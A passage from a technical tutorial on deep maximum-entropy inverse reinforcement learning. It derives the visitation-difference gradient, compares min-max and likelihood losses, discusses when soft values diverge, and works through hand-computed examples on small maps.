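A reward network can avoid the problem if W and L have the same features, since it must then give them the same reward. Weight decay also helps, because a squared penalty eventually outgrows a linear gain, but the final reward gap between W and L then depends on the strength of the penalty. The statistical guarantees for the min-max loss in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) assume linear rewards with weights of bounded length and a loss that curves upwards in every direction. The example violates the last assumption because its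 loss is linear in c.

### When the two losses are equivalent

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that, for any class of bounded rewards, minimising the min-max loss and minimising the likelihood loss are the same problem when the average is over the expert's true distribution of trajectories. With a finite set of demonstrations, they prove it only for deterministic environments. Their setting has a fixed number of steps but allows continuous states and actions. The proof is essentially the telescoping sum above.

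Under the true distribution, either loss exceeds the expert's own causal entropy by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the expert's distribution over trajectories and the model's. This divergence is a standard measure of how badly one distribution approximates another, and it is zero only if the two are identical. (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour allow any weight on the entropy term, which rescales the min-max loss. Here the weight is 1.) If we treat the commuter's ten trips as her true distribution, her entropy is 0.90 and the loss is 0.95, so the divergence is about 0.05, all of it because the model does not distinguish the two bridges.

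The loss measures how well the model predicts behaviour, not how close the learned reward is to the expert's. Different rewards that lead to the same behaviour have the same loss under the true distribution.

A second equivalence connects IRL with behavioural cloning. Take any policy π and let the reward for each action be log π(a | s). The soft value of a state in the last step is then the log of the sum of its action probabilities, log 1 = 0. Working backwards gives every earlier state a value of 0 too, so the soft-optimal policy for this reward is π itself. Because all states have the same value, landing in one rather than another is neither lucky nor unlucky, even if transitions are random. Minimising the min-max loss over rewards of this form is therefore the same as behavioural cloning, which fits the policy directly to the demonstrated actions.

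A reward network that takes the action as input and is flexible enough can represent log π for a cloned policy, and so fit the demonstrations without planning ahead. The advantage of IRL over cloning therefore depends on restricting the reward, for example to a function of the state's features. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour reach a similar conclusion for linear models. Leaving computation aside, they prefer IRL when a simple reward explains the expert's behavior but the expert's policy is hard to describe directly, and cloning when the policy is simple and no reward in the chosen class produces it.

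### Where the losses are convex

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Convexity keeps gradient steps from getting stuck at a local minimum that isn't the global minimum.

The min-max loss is convex in the rewards. For any fixed policy, expected reward plus entropy is a linear function of the rewards plus a constant. V(s_0) is the maximum of these functions over all policies, and a maximum of such functions is convex. Subtracting the expert's reward, which is also linear, keeps the loss convex. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the loss is also convex in the weights, even when transitions are random.

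A hidden layer breaks this. Consider a driver who always takes a street past a park and never an otherwise identical street without one. The feature f is 1 for the park and 0 otherwise, and the reward network has one hidden unit without a nonlinear function, so that

r = a · b · f

where a is the weight into the hidden unit and b the weight out of it. The loss is log(1 + exp(ab)) − ab. It is 0.31 when both weights are 1 and also when both are −1, because the two signs cancel. Halfway between these points both weights are 0 and the loss is 0.69, so it can't be convex. The gradient at the halfway point is also zero, and training that started exactly there would never move. The loss is still convex in the reward ab, but training adjusts a and b.

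The likelihood loss can be non-convex even without a neural network. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two states, x and y, and two steps. The expert begins in x. Action A always leads to y, and action B leads to x or y with equal probability. In the second step, action A earns θ_x in state x or θ_y in state y, and action B earns nothing. In the only demonstration, the expert takes B, lands in y and then takes A.

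A high θ_y makes the second action more probable but counts against the first, since A would have reached y for certain. Raising θ_x makes the first action more probable again. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour compute the likelihood loss at two pairs of rewards and at their midpoint, and the telescoping formula gives the min-max loss at the same points:

| (θ_x, θ_y) | Likelihood loss | Min-max loss |
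|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 1.29 | 0.35 |
| (−1, 3), the midpoint | 1.64 | 0.28 |
| (−4, 2) | 1.48 | 0.43 |

The likelihood loss is higher at the midpoint than at either end, so it is not convex. Gradient steps may still avoid getting stuck, but the usual guarantee that they will doesn't apply. Going from (2, 4) to the midpoint also lowers the min-max loss while raising the likelihood loss. The loss printed by the 2015 algorithm could therefore get worse even as updates using the visitation difference reduce the min-max loss.

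Neither loss is clearly better when transitions are random. The likelihood loss ignores random outcomes but may be hard to minimise. The min-max loss is easier to minimise, at least for linear rewards, but random outcomes add noise to it. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour leave open whether any method can be computationally tractable and as accurate as the number of demonstrations allows, even in environments small enough to list every state. The min-max loss has less of an advantage for reward networks, because it is not convex in the network's weights. The visitation difference is still simple to compute, which is a practical reason to use it.

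### Reward weights as multipliers

In the linear method, the weights are the Lagrange multipliers for feature matching. Gleave and Toyer begin with the Lagrangian

H(π) + θ · (F_π − F_D)

where H is causal entropy, F_π the feature expectation of a policy and F_D that of the demonstrations. Maximising it over policies gives V(s_0) − θ · F_D, which is the min-max loss for a linear reward. We can interpret the multipliers as reward weights because the policy that maximises the Lagrangian satisfies the soft Bellman equations.

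This derivation doesn't carry over to a network with hidden layers, because the inner weights don't multiply any fixed constraint. A nonlinear reward loses the original feature-matching justification, as Gleave and Toyer acknowledge, but keeps the likelihood justification. They add that it still seems to work well in practice.

The multiplier interpretation still applies to the last layer if its output unit is linear. The reward is then w · h(s), where h(s) contains the outputs of the last hidden layer. If we hold the hidden layers fixed, this is the linear method with h as the features. Without weight decay, the best w makes the model's expected hidden outputs match the expert's.

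Training also changes h. When a match is possible, the lowest min-max loss that w can achieve for a given h equals the highest causal entropy of any policy that matches the expected values of h. Adjusting the hidden layers to reduce the loss further therefore searches for features that make this maximum as small as possible. On the commute map, matching the mileage features leaves an entropy of 0.95. If the network had an input that differed between the bridges, it could construct a feature that brought the entropy down to 0.90. The model would then reproduce the driver's ten trips exactly, including any chance variation in how she divided them between the two bridges.

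## The gradient, from visit counts to network weights

To train a reward network by gradient steps, we need the derivative of the loss with respect to each network weight. The weights affect the min-max loss only through the reward map, so we can split the calculation in two. We first work out how the loss changes with the reward of each state, which involves planning but not the network. We then use ordinary backpropagation to find how each reward changes with the weights.

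### Differentiating the soft value

The min-max loss is V(s_0) minus the reward that the expert collected. The second part is easy to differentiate, because raising the reward of a state x by one unit raises the expert's average reward by μ_D(x). For the first part we differentiate the soft Bellman equations. The derivative of a log-sum-exp with respect to one of its Q values is exp(Q − V), which is the probability of that action, so

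∂V(s)/∂r(x) = Σ_a π_θ(a | s) ∂Q(s, a)/∂r(x)

∂Q(s, a)/∂r(x) = 1[s = x] + γ E[∂V(s′)/∂r(x)]

where 1[s = x] is 1 if s is the state x and 0 otherwise. Together these equations are a recipe for counting visits. Count 1 if the current state is x, choose an action from the policy, move to the next state and repeat. Starting from s_0, the total is the expected number of visits to x:

∂V(s_0)/∂r(x) = μ_θ(x)

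Gleave and Toyer derive the same result for any differentiable reward, though they differentiate directly with respect to the weights.

We can check this on the commute map. The fitted model sends 20% of trips over the north bridge, so raising that bridge's reward by 0.1 should raise the soft value at home by about 0.02. It rises from 0.5108 to 0.5316.

The derivative of the min-max loss with respect to r(x) is therefore μ_θ(x) − μ_D(x). To reduce the loss, training moves the reward map in the opposite direction, which is the visitation difference μ_D − μ_θ. This raises the reward where the expert goes more often than the model and lowers it where the expert goes less often.

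When γ is below 1, a visit at step t is weighted by γ^t in this derivative, and we have to discount the expert's visits the same way. The open-source Python library imitation, which includes a maximum causal entropy IRL algorithm for small MDPs, raises an error if γ is not 1 and the demonstrations are a loose collection of transitions, because it can't discount them without time steps.

### From rewards to weights

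By the chain rule, the direction that reduces the loss is

Σ_s (μ_D(s) − μ_θ(s)) ∂r_θ(s)/∂θ

If the reward is a weighted sum of features, ∂r_θ(s)/∂θ is f(s), and the full gradient reduces to the earlier F_D − F_θ. For a network, backpropagation computes ∂r_θ(s)/∂θ. *Watch This* (Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner, 2016) labels the first factor of the gradient "MaxEnt" and the second "Backpropagation". Changing the architecture changes only the second factor. In a worked example from the documentation of the imitation library, the true reward is not linear in the state's two coordinates, and the training function takes the hidden layer sizes as an argument.

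It helps to write the gradient out for a network with one hidden layer. Let δ(s) = μ_D(s) − μ_θ(s), and let the reward be

r(s) = Σ_j w_j h_j(s), with h_j(s) = max(0, u_j·f(s) + b_j)

The directions for the three kinds of weight are then

| Weight | Direction that reduces the loss |
|---|---|
| Output weight w_j | Σ_s δ(s) h_j(s) |
| Input weights u_j | w_j Σ_{s: h_j(s) > 0} δ(s) f(s) |
| Bias b_j | w_j Σ_{s: h_j(s) > 0} δ(s) |

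The second row looks like the linear gradient, except that it includes only the states in which hidden unit j is active and multiplies the result by the unit's output weight, w_j. If the expert visits these states more often than the model does and w_j is positive, the bias increases, which raises the rewards of all these states. States that neither the expert nor the model visits contribute nothing to the sums, but their rewards still change if they share active units with states that do contribute.

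A convolutional network applies the same filters at every cell of the map, so the gradient for a filter weight sums contributions from the whole map. Wulfmeier and colleagues compare this to training on a batch of small patches, one around each cell. Processing the whole map at once gives the same result with less computation when filters are wider than one cell, because neighbouring patches overlap.

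### Keeping the planner out of backpropagation

The gradient contains no derivative of the policy, even though the policy depends on the rewards. When we raised the north bridge's reward by 0.1, the share of trips using that bridge rose from 20% to 21.6%. If the policy had stayed the same, its expected reward plus entropy would have risen by exactly 0.0200, and the change of policy added only 0.0008. For a rise of 0.01, a tenth as large, the change of policy adds about 0.000008, a hundredth as much. Its contribution shrinks faster than the rise in reward, so it does not affect the derivative.

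This happens because the soft-optimal policy already maximises expected reward plus entropy, so a small change in the policy has no first-order effect on that sum. The policy's response to a change in reward therefore contributes zero to the derivative of V(s_0). Economists call this the envelope theorem.

A program can therefore treat the visit counts as fixed numbers and use a surrogate loss, meaning a simpler expression with the right gradient:

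surrogate loss = Σ_s (μ_θ(s) − μ_D(s)) r_θ(s), with μ_θ and μ_D held constant

Minimising this expression moves the weights in the right direction; if the brackets held μ_D − μ_θ, we would have to maximise it. At every training step, the imitation library copies the rewards out of the network as plain numbers, plans with them, counts visits, subtracts the expert's visits and multiplies the differences by the network's original outputs. Backpropagation therefore doesn't pass through the planner. *Deep Multi-Intentional Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Multi-Function Radar Inverse Cognition* (Feng, Jiang and Tang, 2024) does much the same to infer a radar's objectives from its actions, but counts transitions instead of states. Its pseudocode backpropagates from the visitation difference itself. This must be a mistake, with the reward intended instead, since nothing connects those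 counts to the network.

The value of the surrogate loss is not a measure of progress. On the commute map, with the motorway weight at 0, we get:

| Local weight | Model's trips by bridge | Surrogate loss | Min-max loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 0 | 1.10 |
| −0.14 | 54% | −0.07 | 0.99 |
| −0.27 (fitted) | 40% | 0 | 0.95 |

The surrogate is zero before training because all the rewards are zero, and zero afterwards because the model and the driver collect the same average reward. In between, it falls and then rises, so a plot of it would wrongly suggest that the second half of training had failed. A comment in the imitation library's code rightly puts "loss" in quotation marks. Adding the policy's causal entropy to the surrogate recovers the min-max loss, because V(s_0) is expected reward plus entropy.

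Holding the counts μ_θ constant is essential. If backpropagation also ran through them, training would minimise the surrogate itself. On this map, it would stop almost exactly at the middle row, with 54% of trips over the bridges instead of the driver's 40%.

### What matches when training stops

Training stops making progress when the gradient is zero. Without weight decay, this means that for every weight θ_j

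Σ_s μ_D(s) ∂r_θ(s)/∂θ_j = Σ_s μ_θ(s) ∂r_θ(s)/∂θ_j

The two sides are the expected sums of ∂r_θ/∂θ_j along the expert's trajectories and along the model's. In the linear method these derivatives are the input features, so the feature expectations match. In a network they are functions learned in training, so the expectations of the input features need not match.

If the last layer is linear, the derivative with respect to an output weight is the output of a hidden unit. The expected outputs of the last hidden layer therefore match between the expert and the model, just as hand-chosen features would. For the network with one hidden layer, the table of directions also shows that, for each hidden unit with a nonzero output weight, the expert and the model make the same expected number of visits to the states where the unit is active and have the same feature expectations within those states.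 If the output unit has a bias, whose derivative is 1 in every state, the average number of states per trip matches too.

Weight decay prevents an exact match. With N demonstrations and a prior variance of σ², the two sides for weight j differ by θ_j / (Nσ²), so the mismatch is largest for the largest weights and shrinks as the number of demonstrations grows.

A zero gradient is a weaker condition than equal visits to every state by the model and the demonstrations. The imitation library has a stopping rule for each condition, and training ends when either rule is met. One requires the visits to every state to match to within 0.001, and the other requires the length of the gradient to be at most 0.0001. With mileage features, training on the commute map can only meet the second rule, because the model's visits to the two bridges never match those in the demonstrations.

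### The guarantee about the expert's return

Abbeel and Ng showed that a policy with the expert's feature expectations earns the expert's return under any reward that is a weighted sum of the features. The proof relies only on this match, so it also applies to learned features. If the expected outputs of the last hidden layer, h(s), match the expert's, the model earns the same return as the expert under the reward c·h(s) for any coefficients c.

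The surrogate loss ends at zero because the learned reward is a weighted sum of the hidden outputs. But we want to evaluate the model under the expert's true reward, which is not guaranteed to be such a sum. In the linear method, a designer at least chose features that seemed likely to matter to the expert, whereas a network learns features that help to fit the demonstrations.

Take the earlier left-turn reward, −1 on a quiet street and −3 on a four-lane road, and suppose that the network has a single hidden unit

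h = max(0, L + B − 1.5)

which is active only for left turns on four-lane roads. Per trip, the driver makes 0.1 of these turns and 0.2 left turns on quiet streets. The model makes 0.1 and 0.5. The gradient is zero for every weight, because visits match wherever the unit is active. Yet the driver's return from left turns is −0.5 and the model's is −0.8. The network has the inputs to represent the true reward, and with a second hidden unit it could do so, but gradient steps from here will not improve it.

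We can still bound the damage. If some combination of the hidden outputs is within ε of the true reward in every state, the expert's return and the model's differ by at most

ε Σ_s |μ_D(s) − μ_θ(s)|

On the commute map the sum is 0.2. We can compute it after training from the two sets of visits, but we can't compute ε without the true reward. We can avoid assumptions about ε only when the sum is zero, and even then the match is with the recorded trips, which may differ from the expert's long-run behaviour.

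### Differentiating through the planner

Some methods calculate how the values and the policy change with the reward weights. They usually minimise the likelihood loss, which requires the derivative of log π_θ(a | s) at each demonstrated action. Since log π_θ(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), this derivative is the derivative of Q minus the derivative of V.

*Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Sui and Burdick, 2017) develops such a method for the older exp Q* model, which it extends to exp(bQ*), where b is the confidence placed in the expert's choices. The method has to deal with the maximum in ordinary planning, which has no derivative where two options tie. On the commute map, Elm Street leads to two equally good bridges. A small increase in the north bridge's reward raises Elm Street's ordinary value by the same amount, but a decrease changes nothing because the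 driver can take the south bridge. The slope is therefore 1 on one side and 0 on the other. The soft value does have a derivative there, because its slope is 1/2 on both sides.

Li and colleagues therefore replace the maximum with a smooth approximation. One version is

V(s) = (1/k) log Σ_a exp(k Q(s, a))

which approaches the true maximum as k grows. They then differentiate both Bellman equations, as we did above, but with respect to θ, and apply the resulting equations repeatedly until the derivatives of V and Q settle in every state. Finally, they use these derivatives to raise the probability of each observed action. With k = b = 1, their smoothed model is exactly the soft-optimal policy, and the method gives the exact gradient of the likelihood loss. Large k brings it close to the exp(bQ*) model.

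This approach works with separate actions and does not need complete trajectories. Li and Burdick (2017), in *Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Bellman Gradient Iteration*, update the reward after every observed action and store only the latest observation and the current weights. They intend it for uses such as long-term monitoring of a person's movements, where the recording never ends. But Bellman gradient iteration must also store one derivative for each combination of state and weight. For a grid of 1,024 states and a network of 10,000 weights, that is about 10 million derivatives of V alone, whereas the visitation difference has 1,024 numbers.

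The likelihood loss is also harder to minimise. Li and colleagues say that it is convex for a linear reward if planning uses the true maximum, and close to convex if k is large. The two-state example from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour contradicts the first claim. With the true maximum and θ_y = 4, the loss is 2.15 at θ_x = −2 and at θ_x = 0, but 1.33 at θ_x = 2. If the loss were convex, its value at θ_x = 0 would be at most 1.74, the average of the other two. In practice, Li and colleagues also sensibly start from several random points.

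Automatic differentiation is another option. Feng and colleagues run a fixed number of rounds of value iteration and backpropagate the likelihood loss through all of them. This avoids storing a derivative for every weight, but the program generally has to keep the intermediate results of each round. They state that when the parameter controlling randomness is 1, their policy matches that of maximum-entropy IRL. This seems wrong, because their update gives each state the average of its Q values under the policy, which leaves out the entropy. On the commute map, Elm Street would have a value of −1.10 instead of −0.41, and the motorway would get 75% of trips instead of 60%.

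Even the likelihood loss doesn't require backpropagation through the planner. The derivative of Q(s, a) with respect to r(x) is the expected number of visits to x when the model starts in s, takes action a and then follows π_θ. We can therefore compute the direction for the reward map by counting the model's expected visits after each demonstrated action, subtracting the visits expected from the same state before the action is chosen, and then using a surrogate loss as before. This assumes that the transition probabilities are fixed. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* (2016) learns the transition probabilities too, so the derivative has extra terms for how those probabilities change the values.

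### Is the objective differentiable without approximations?

In their 2015 paper, Wulfmeier and colleagues claim that the maximum-entropy objective is fully differentiable with respect to the network's weights "without approximations". They are right on the most important point, which is that the log-sum-exp introduces no smoothing error, because it is part of the model of the expert rather than an approximation to a maximum. The visitation difference is the exact gradient of the min-max loss with respect to the rewards, but when transitions are random it is generally not the gradient of the likelihood loss.

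The claim also assumes that the soft value exists. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics* contains a proof that the converged soft Q values are differentiable when γ is below 1. With γ = 1 they may not even be finite. Consider a single state with a reward of c per step, where the expert can either wait or leave for a goal with a value of 0. Solving the soft Bellman equations gives

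V = c − log(1 − exp(c))

if c is negative, and there is no finite solution otherwise. A new network with outputs near zero could easily produce such a reward. The 2015 algorithm takes γ as an input but omits it from the printed value update, which repeats until values change by less than a tolerance ε. If c = 0, the value after n rounds is log n. This grows without limit, but so slowly that the algorithm would eventually stop and return a number anyway.

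The network is also not differentiable everywhere. Wulfmeier and colleagues use rectified linear units, which compute max(0, z) and have a bend at z = 0. The earlier left-turn network, with h = max(0, L + B − 1), is at this bend for every left turn on a quiet street. Raising the bias slightly would increase h, while lowering it would leave h at 0. *In-Trajectory Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that soft values are smooth in the weights, but the proof assumes a smooth reward, which rules out these units. In practice, software uses one of the two slopes at the bend, and this rarely causes trouble.

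Numerical shortcuts probably matter more. The 2015 algorithm plans until the values have nearly converged but counts visits for a fixed number of steps. If many of the model's trips are still unfinished at that point, the counts are too low and their difference from μ_D is no longer the gradient of the loss. Using the same finite number of steps for planning and counting solves this. The imitation library almost does so, but its visit counts include the state reached after the last action, while its planner assigns no reward to that visit. The extra visit makes little difference over a long trajectory but could noticeably change the gradient for a trip of three or four steps.

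## The training algorithm and an example computed by hand

Each training iteration uses the current network to compute a reward for every state, plans with those rewards, compares the model's state visits with the expert's, and adjusts the network weights. In the pseudocode below, T(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a, η is the step size, N is the number of demonstrations, and σ² is the variance of the prior on the weights.

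```
μ_D ← average visits in the demonstrations, leaving out the goal
θ   ← small random weights

repeat
    # 1. Forward pass
    r(s) ← network(f(s), θ)  for every state s

    # 2. Soft value iteration
    V(s) ← −∞  for every state s
    repeat
        V(goal) ← 0
        Q(s, a) ← r(s) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′)
        V(s)    ← log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)
    until no V(s) changes by more than ε
    π(a | s) ← exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

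    # 3. Policy propagation
    m ← probability of starting in each state;  μ_θ ← 0
    repeat until almost nothing is left in m
        m(goal) ← 0
        μ_θ ← μ_θ + m
        m(s′) ← γ Σ_s Σ_a m(s) π(a | s) T(s′ | s, a)

    # 4. Subtraction
    δ ← μ_D − μ_θ

    # 5. Backpropagation
    g ← Σ_s δ(s) ∂r(s)/∂θ

    # 6. Weight update
    θ ← θ + η (g − θ / (Nσ²))
```

This is the algorithm that Wulfmeier and colleagues printed, with the missing discount factor and weight decay restored. Their propagation step also swaps s and s′ in the transition probabilities, so a program that copied it literally would move state visits against the direction of the transitions.

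### Planning and counting visits

Soft value iteration works outwards from the goal, so after the first round only states one move away have finite values. On a deterministic map with γ = 1, exp V(s) after k rounds is the sum of exp(total reward) over all routes from s that reach the goal in at most k moves.

Starting the values at −∞ can fail when transitions are random. If every action has some chance of landing somewhere other than the goal, the average over next states always includes a −∞, and no value ever becomes finite. Starting them at zero avoids this but may require a different stopping rule. Wulfmeier and colleagues stop when no value has risen by more than ε, which works when values start at −∞ because they can only rise. When values start at zero, negative rewards make them fall, so this rule could stop planning after one round.

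Policy propagation works in the other direction, forward from the start. It gives the starting state a probability of 1 (or divides that probability among several starting states), moves the probability forward according to the policy and the transition probabilities, and adds up the probability at each state over all time steps to get μ_θ.

If every trajectory has the same length, planning takes exactly that many rounds and doesn't need to converge. The policy then depends on how many steps remain, as in Gleave and Toyer's version, so the program has to store a separate policy for each step.

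### Goal states

Setting V(goal) to 0 in every round keeps the network's reward for the goal from affecting planning. Setting m(goal) to 0 removes finished trips, which would otherwise count as a new visit to the goal at every remaining step.

The model's visits therefore exclude the goal, and μ_D has to exclude it too. Otherwise the visitation difference at the goal is +1 in every iteration, however well the model fits. Each update would then push the goal's reward up, and because the network uses the same weights for every state, it would also raise the rewards of states that resemble the goal.

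Because the goal's value is fixed, a constant cost per step favours short trips, as on the commute map, and a constant gain favours delaying arrival. Gleave and Toyer warn that many implementations unintentionally assume a reward of zero after an episode ends, and that some network architectures can only produce rewards of one sign. Such an implementation may "solve" a task regardless of what it learns, or never solve it. In Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, a constant positive reward until the robot falls over is enough to produce behaviour that looks competent. Gleave and Toyer suggest learning a reward for the state after the episode ends, or using episodes of fixed length when comparing algorithms.

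### What an iteration costs

The table gives approximate numbers of operations for S states, A actions, B possible next states per action and W network weights. K is the number of planning rounds and, for simplicity, also the number of propagation steps. The last column is for a 32×32 grid with five deterministic actions, K = 100 and the 46-weight network from the Binaryworld example.

| Step | Operations | 32×32 grid |
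|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | S × W | 47,000 |
| Soft value iteration | K × S × A × B | 512,000 |
| Policy propagation | K × S × A × B | 512,000 |
| Subtraction | S | 1,000 |
| Backpropagation | about 2 × S × W | 94,000 |
| Weight update | W | 46 |

Planning and propagation take most of the computing time here, but with 10,000 weights the network would take most of it. Computing time also rises if the reward depends on more than the state. Feng and colleagues give their network a state, an action and the next state, so it has to run once for every possible transition, or about 5,000 times on this grid instead of 1,024.

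When γ is below 1, each planning round multiplies the largest error in the values by at most γ, a result that *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states as a lemma. If every value is within e of its final level, the expected next values are also within e, so the Q values are within γe. The log-sum-exp can't change by more than the largest change in Q, so the new values are also within γe. Cutting the error by a factor of 1,000 therefore takes at most 66 rounds with γ = 0.9 and 688 with γ = 0.99.

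Values that change little between rounds can still have a large error. With γ = 0.99, values that have just changed by 0.01 may still be off by almost 1. But an error that is the same in every state cancels out of the policy, so the policy often settles before the values do.

With γ = 1 and values initialized to −∞, planning needs at least as many rounds as there are moves between the goal and the furthest state. This is slow on a road network. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023) used driving demonstrations that average about 100 road segments. Each destination is also a separate goal that needs its own planning run, although trips to the same destination could share one.

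The Google researchers reduced the number of rounds by setting each state's starting value to the total reward of its best route, which a standard shortest-path algorithm finds quickly. These values are closer to the final ones because they already include one complete route from every state, and using them made training 16% faster. Simplifying the road graph helped more. The researchers merged each segment that had only one exit with the segment after it, and split junctions with unusually many exits. On a graph of about 124,000 nodes, this raised training speed from 0.37 to 0.99 steps per second. The final worldwide model also used a planner that needed less computation, but still took 1.4 GPU-years to train.

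Policy propagation can also solve a system of linear equations instead of running in rounds. The expected number of visits to a state equals the probability of starting there plus the expected number of arrivals from other states, which gives one equation per state. In the Google tests, solving these equations was faster on graphs of up to about 10,000 nodes but not on larger ones.

Planning has to work with V itself and not with exp V, because exp V shrinks exponentially with distance from the goal. At a soft value of −800, ordinary double-precision arithmetic rounds exp V to zero, and the program can no longer compare the options there. The usual remedy is to subtract the largest Q value, M, before taking exponentials:

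V = M + log Σ_a exp(Q_a − M)

The Google researchers tried an off-the-shelf eigenvector solver, which had no such logarithmic version. It was accurate near the destination, but further away it returned negative values for exp V, which have no real logarithm.

### When undiscounted soft values diverge

With γ = 1, a negative reward was enough to keep the soft value of a single waiting state finite, but on a larger map the values can be infinite even if every reward is negative. Suppose two parallel streets lead from junction X to junction Y, one street leads back from Y to X, and Y also has an exit to the goal. Each of the three streets has a reward of r. A driver can make n laps from X back to X in 2ⁿ ways, and the laps multiply the weight of each route by exp(2rn). The total weight of all routes with n laps is therefore proportional to

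(2 exp(2r))ⁿ

If r = −0.5, each extra lap multiplies the total by 0.74, so the sum over all n is finite. If r = −0.3, each extra lap multiplies it by 1.10, because the number of routes grows faster than their weights shrink, and the sum diverges. The sum is finite only when r < −½ log 2 ≈ −0.35. Ordinary planning doesn't have this problem at r = −0.3, since the best route makes no laps.

When the values diverge, they rise by roughly the same amount in every round, and the probability of taking the exit falls towards zero. The policy favours driving in circles, despite a reward of −0.6 per lap, because there are so many possible circular routes. Some trips therefore always remain unfinished during policy propagation.

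For any deterministic map, we can build a matrix whose entry for each pair of non-goal states is the sum of exp(reward) over the moves from the first state to the second. An appendix to *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* proves that the loss is finite if the largest eigenvalue of this matrix is below 1 and infinite if it is above 1. (A sentence in the main text mistakenly reverses these two cases.) In the example, the largest eigenvalue is √2 exp(r), which is 0.86 at r = −0.5 and 1.05 at r = −0.3.

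A quick test is to add up the exponentials of the rewards for all non-goal moves from each state. If every sum is less than 1, the values are finite, because the largest eigenvalue can't exceed the largest row sum. The values can also be finite when the test fails, as at r = −0.5, where the sum at X is 1.21.

Planning converges more slowly near the dividing line. It takes about 45 rounds to cut the weight of the missing routes by a factor of 1,000 at r = −0.5, and about 515 rounds at r = −0.36.

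A new network's outputs are near zero, which usually makes the loss infinite. In the middle of a grid with five actions, rewards of zero give a row sum of 5. An initial output bias of −2 would lower the sum to 0.68. The Google researchers saw large spikes in the loss when rewards came close to zero. They controlled this with careful starting weights, learning rates and stopping conditions, and they fine-tuned every model from hand-tuned route costs. They also allowed only rewards of zero or below, but the two junctions show that this is not enough by itself. For linear rewards, they prove that the weights with a finite loss form a convex set, so any weights on a straight line between two such settings also give a finite loss. The proof doesn't cover networks with hidden layers.

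Any γ below 1 guarantees finite values, but the model can still favor wandering over reaching the goal. With five actions, rewards of zero and γ = 0.99, entropy alone gives wandering forever a value of log 5 / 0.01 ≈ 161, while the goal has a value of 0. The model would almost never enter the goal until training had lowered the other rewards.

### Four routes worked by hand

The next example has no loops, so we can set γ = 1 and compute every number by hand. From the start state, an agent picks one of four states, each of which leads directly to the goal. A state can have feature x₁, feature x₂, both or neither, and the expert prefers states that have exactly one.

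| State (x₁, x₂) | μ_D | μ_θ before training | Visitation difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.1 | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| (0, 1) | 0.4 | 0.25 | +0.15 |
| (1, 0) | 0.4 | 0.25 | +0.15 |
| (1, 1) | 0.1 | 0.25 | −0.15 |

We first try a linear reward, θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, with both weights at zero, so every reward is zero. The first round of soft value iteration gives each of the four states a value of 0, the second gives the start a value of log 4 ≈ 1.386, and the third changes nothing, so planning stops. The policy picks each of the four states with probability 0.25, and propagating it from the start gives each an expected visitation frequency of 0.25.

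The gradient for θ₁ is the sum of the visitation differences of the two states with x₁ = 1, which are +0.15 and −0.15. They cancel, and the same happens for θ₂, because the uniform policy already matches the expert's feature expectations of 0.5 and 0.5. The loss is convex for a linear reward, so a zero gradient means these weights are optimal. The linear model therefore cannot learn the preference, and more demonstrations with the same frequencies would not help.

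Now take a network with two hidden units:

r = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂, with h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

In the order of the table, h₁ is 0, 1, 1, 2 and h₂ is 0, 0, 0, 1. The second unit is the one from the left-turn example and is active only in states with both features. We keep the hidden weights fixed for now and start with v₁ = v₂ = 0, so the rewards, the policy and the visitation differences are the same as before. The gradients are

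v₁: (0.15 × 1) + (0.15 × 1) − (0.15 × 2) = 0

v₂: −0.15 × 1 = −0.15

A step of size 1 moves v₂ to −0.15 and leaves v₁ at 0. The state (1, 1) now has a reward of −0.15, and the other three still have 0. The soft value of the start is log(3 + exp(−0.15)) ≈ 1.351, and the policy picks (1, 1) with probability 0.223 and each of the others with probability 0.259. The visitation differences become −0.159, 0.141, 0.141 and −0.123, and the new gradients are

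v₁: 0.141 + 0.141 − (2 × 0.123) ≈ 0.036

v₂: −0.123

The weight v₁ can start to rise because the model now visits (1, 1) less often, so that state's contribution to the gradient no longer cancels the contributions from (0, 1) and (1, 0).

| | v₁ | v₂ | P(0, 0) | P(0, 1) and P(1, 0), each | P(1, 1) | Mean log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | −1.386 |
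| After 1 step | 0 | −0.150 | 0.259 | 0.259 | 0.223 | −1.366 |
| After 2 steps | 0.036 | −0.273 | 0.257 | 0.266 | 0.210 | −1.350 |
| Optimum | 1.386 | −2.773 | 0.100 | 0.400 | 0.100 | −1.194 |

At the optimum, v₁ = ln 4 and v₂ = −2 ln 4. A state with one feature has a reward of ln 4, which makes it four times as likely as (0, 0). A state with both features would have a reward of 2 ln 4, but the h₂ term reduces it to zero. The model then reproduces the expert's frequencies exactly, so the gradient is zero.

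Steps of size 1 approach this optimum slowly because, near it, each step removes only about 3% of the remaining error in the direction where the loss is flattest. Wulfmeier and colleagues used AdaGrad, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size separately for each weight.

In real training the hidden weights move too. Write the second unit as h₂ = max(0, u₁x₁ + u₂x₂ + b), with u₁ = u₂ = 1 and b = −1. The gradient for u₁ is v₂ times the sum of δ(s)x₁(s) over the states where the unit is active. It is zero in the first iteration because v₂ is zero. (With the hidden weights and biases at zero too, training would be stuck, as in the park example.) After the first step, only (1, 1) is active, so the gradient for u₁ is

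−0.15 × (−0.123) × 1 ≈ +0.018

A larger u₁ raises h₂ in state (1, 1). Since v₂ is negative, this lowers the reward of that state, which the model still visits too often.

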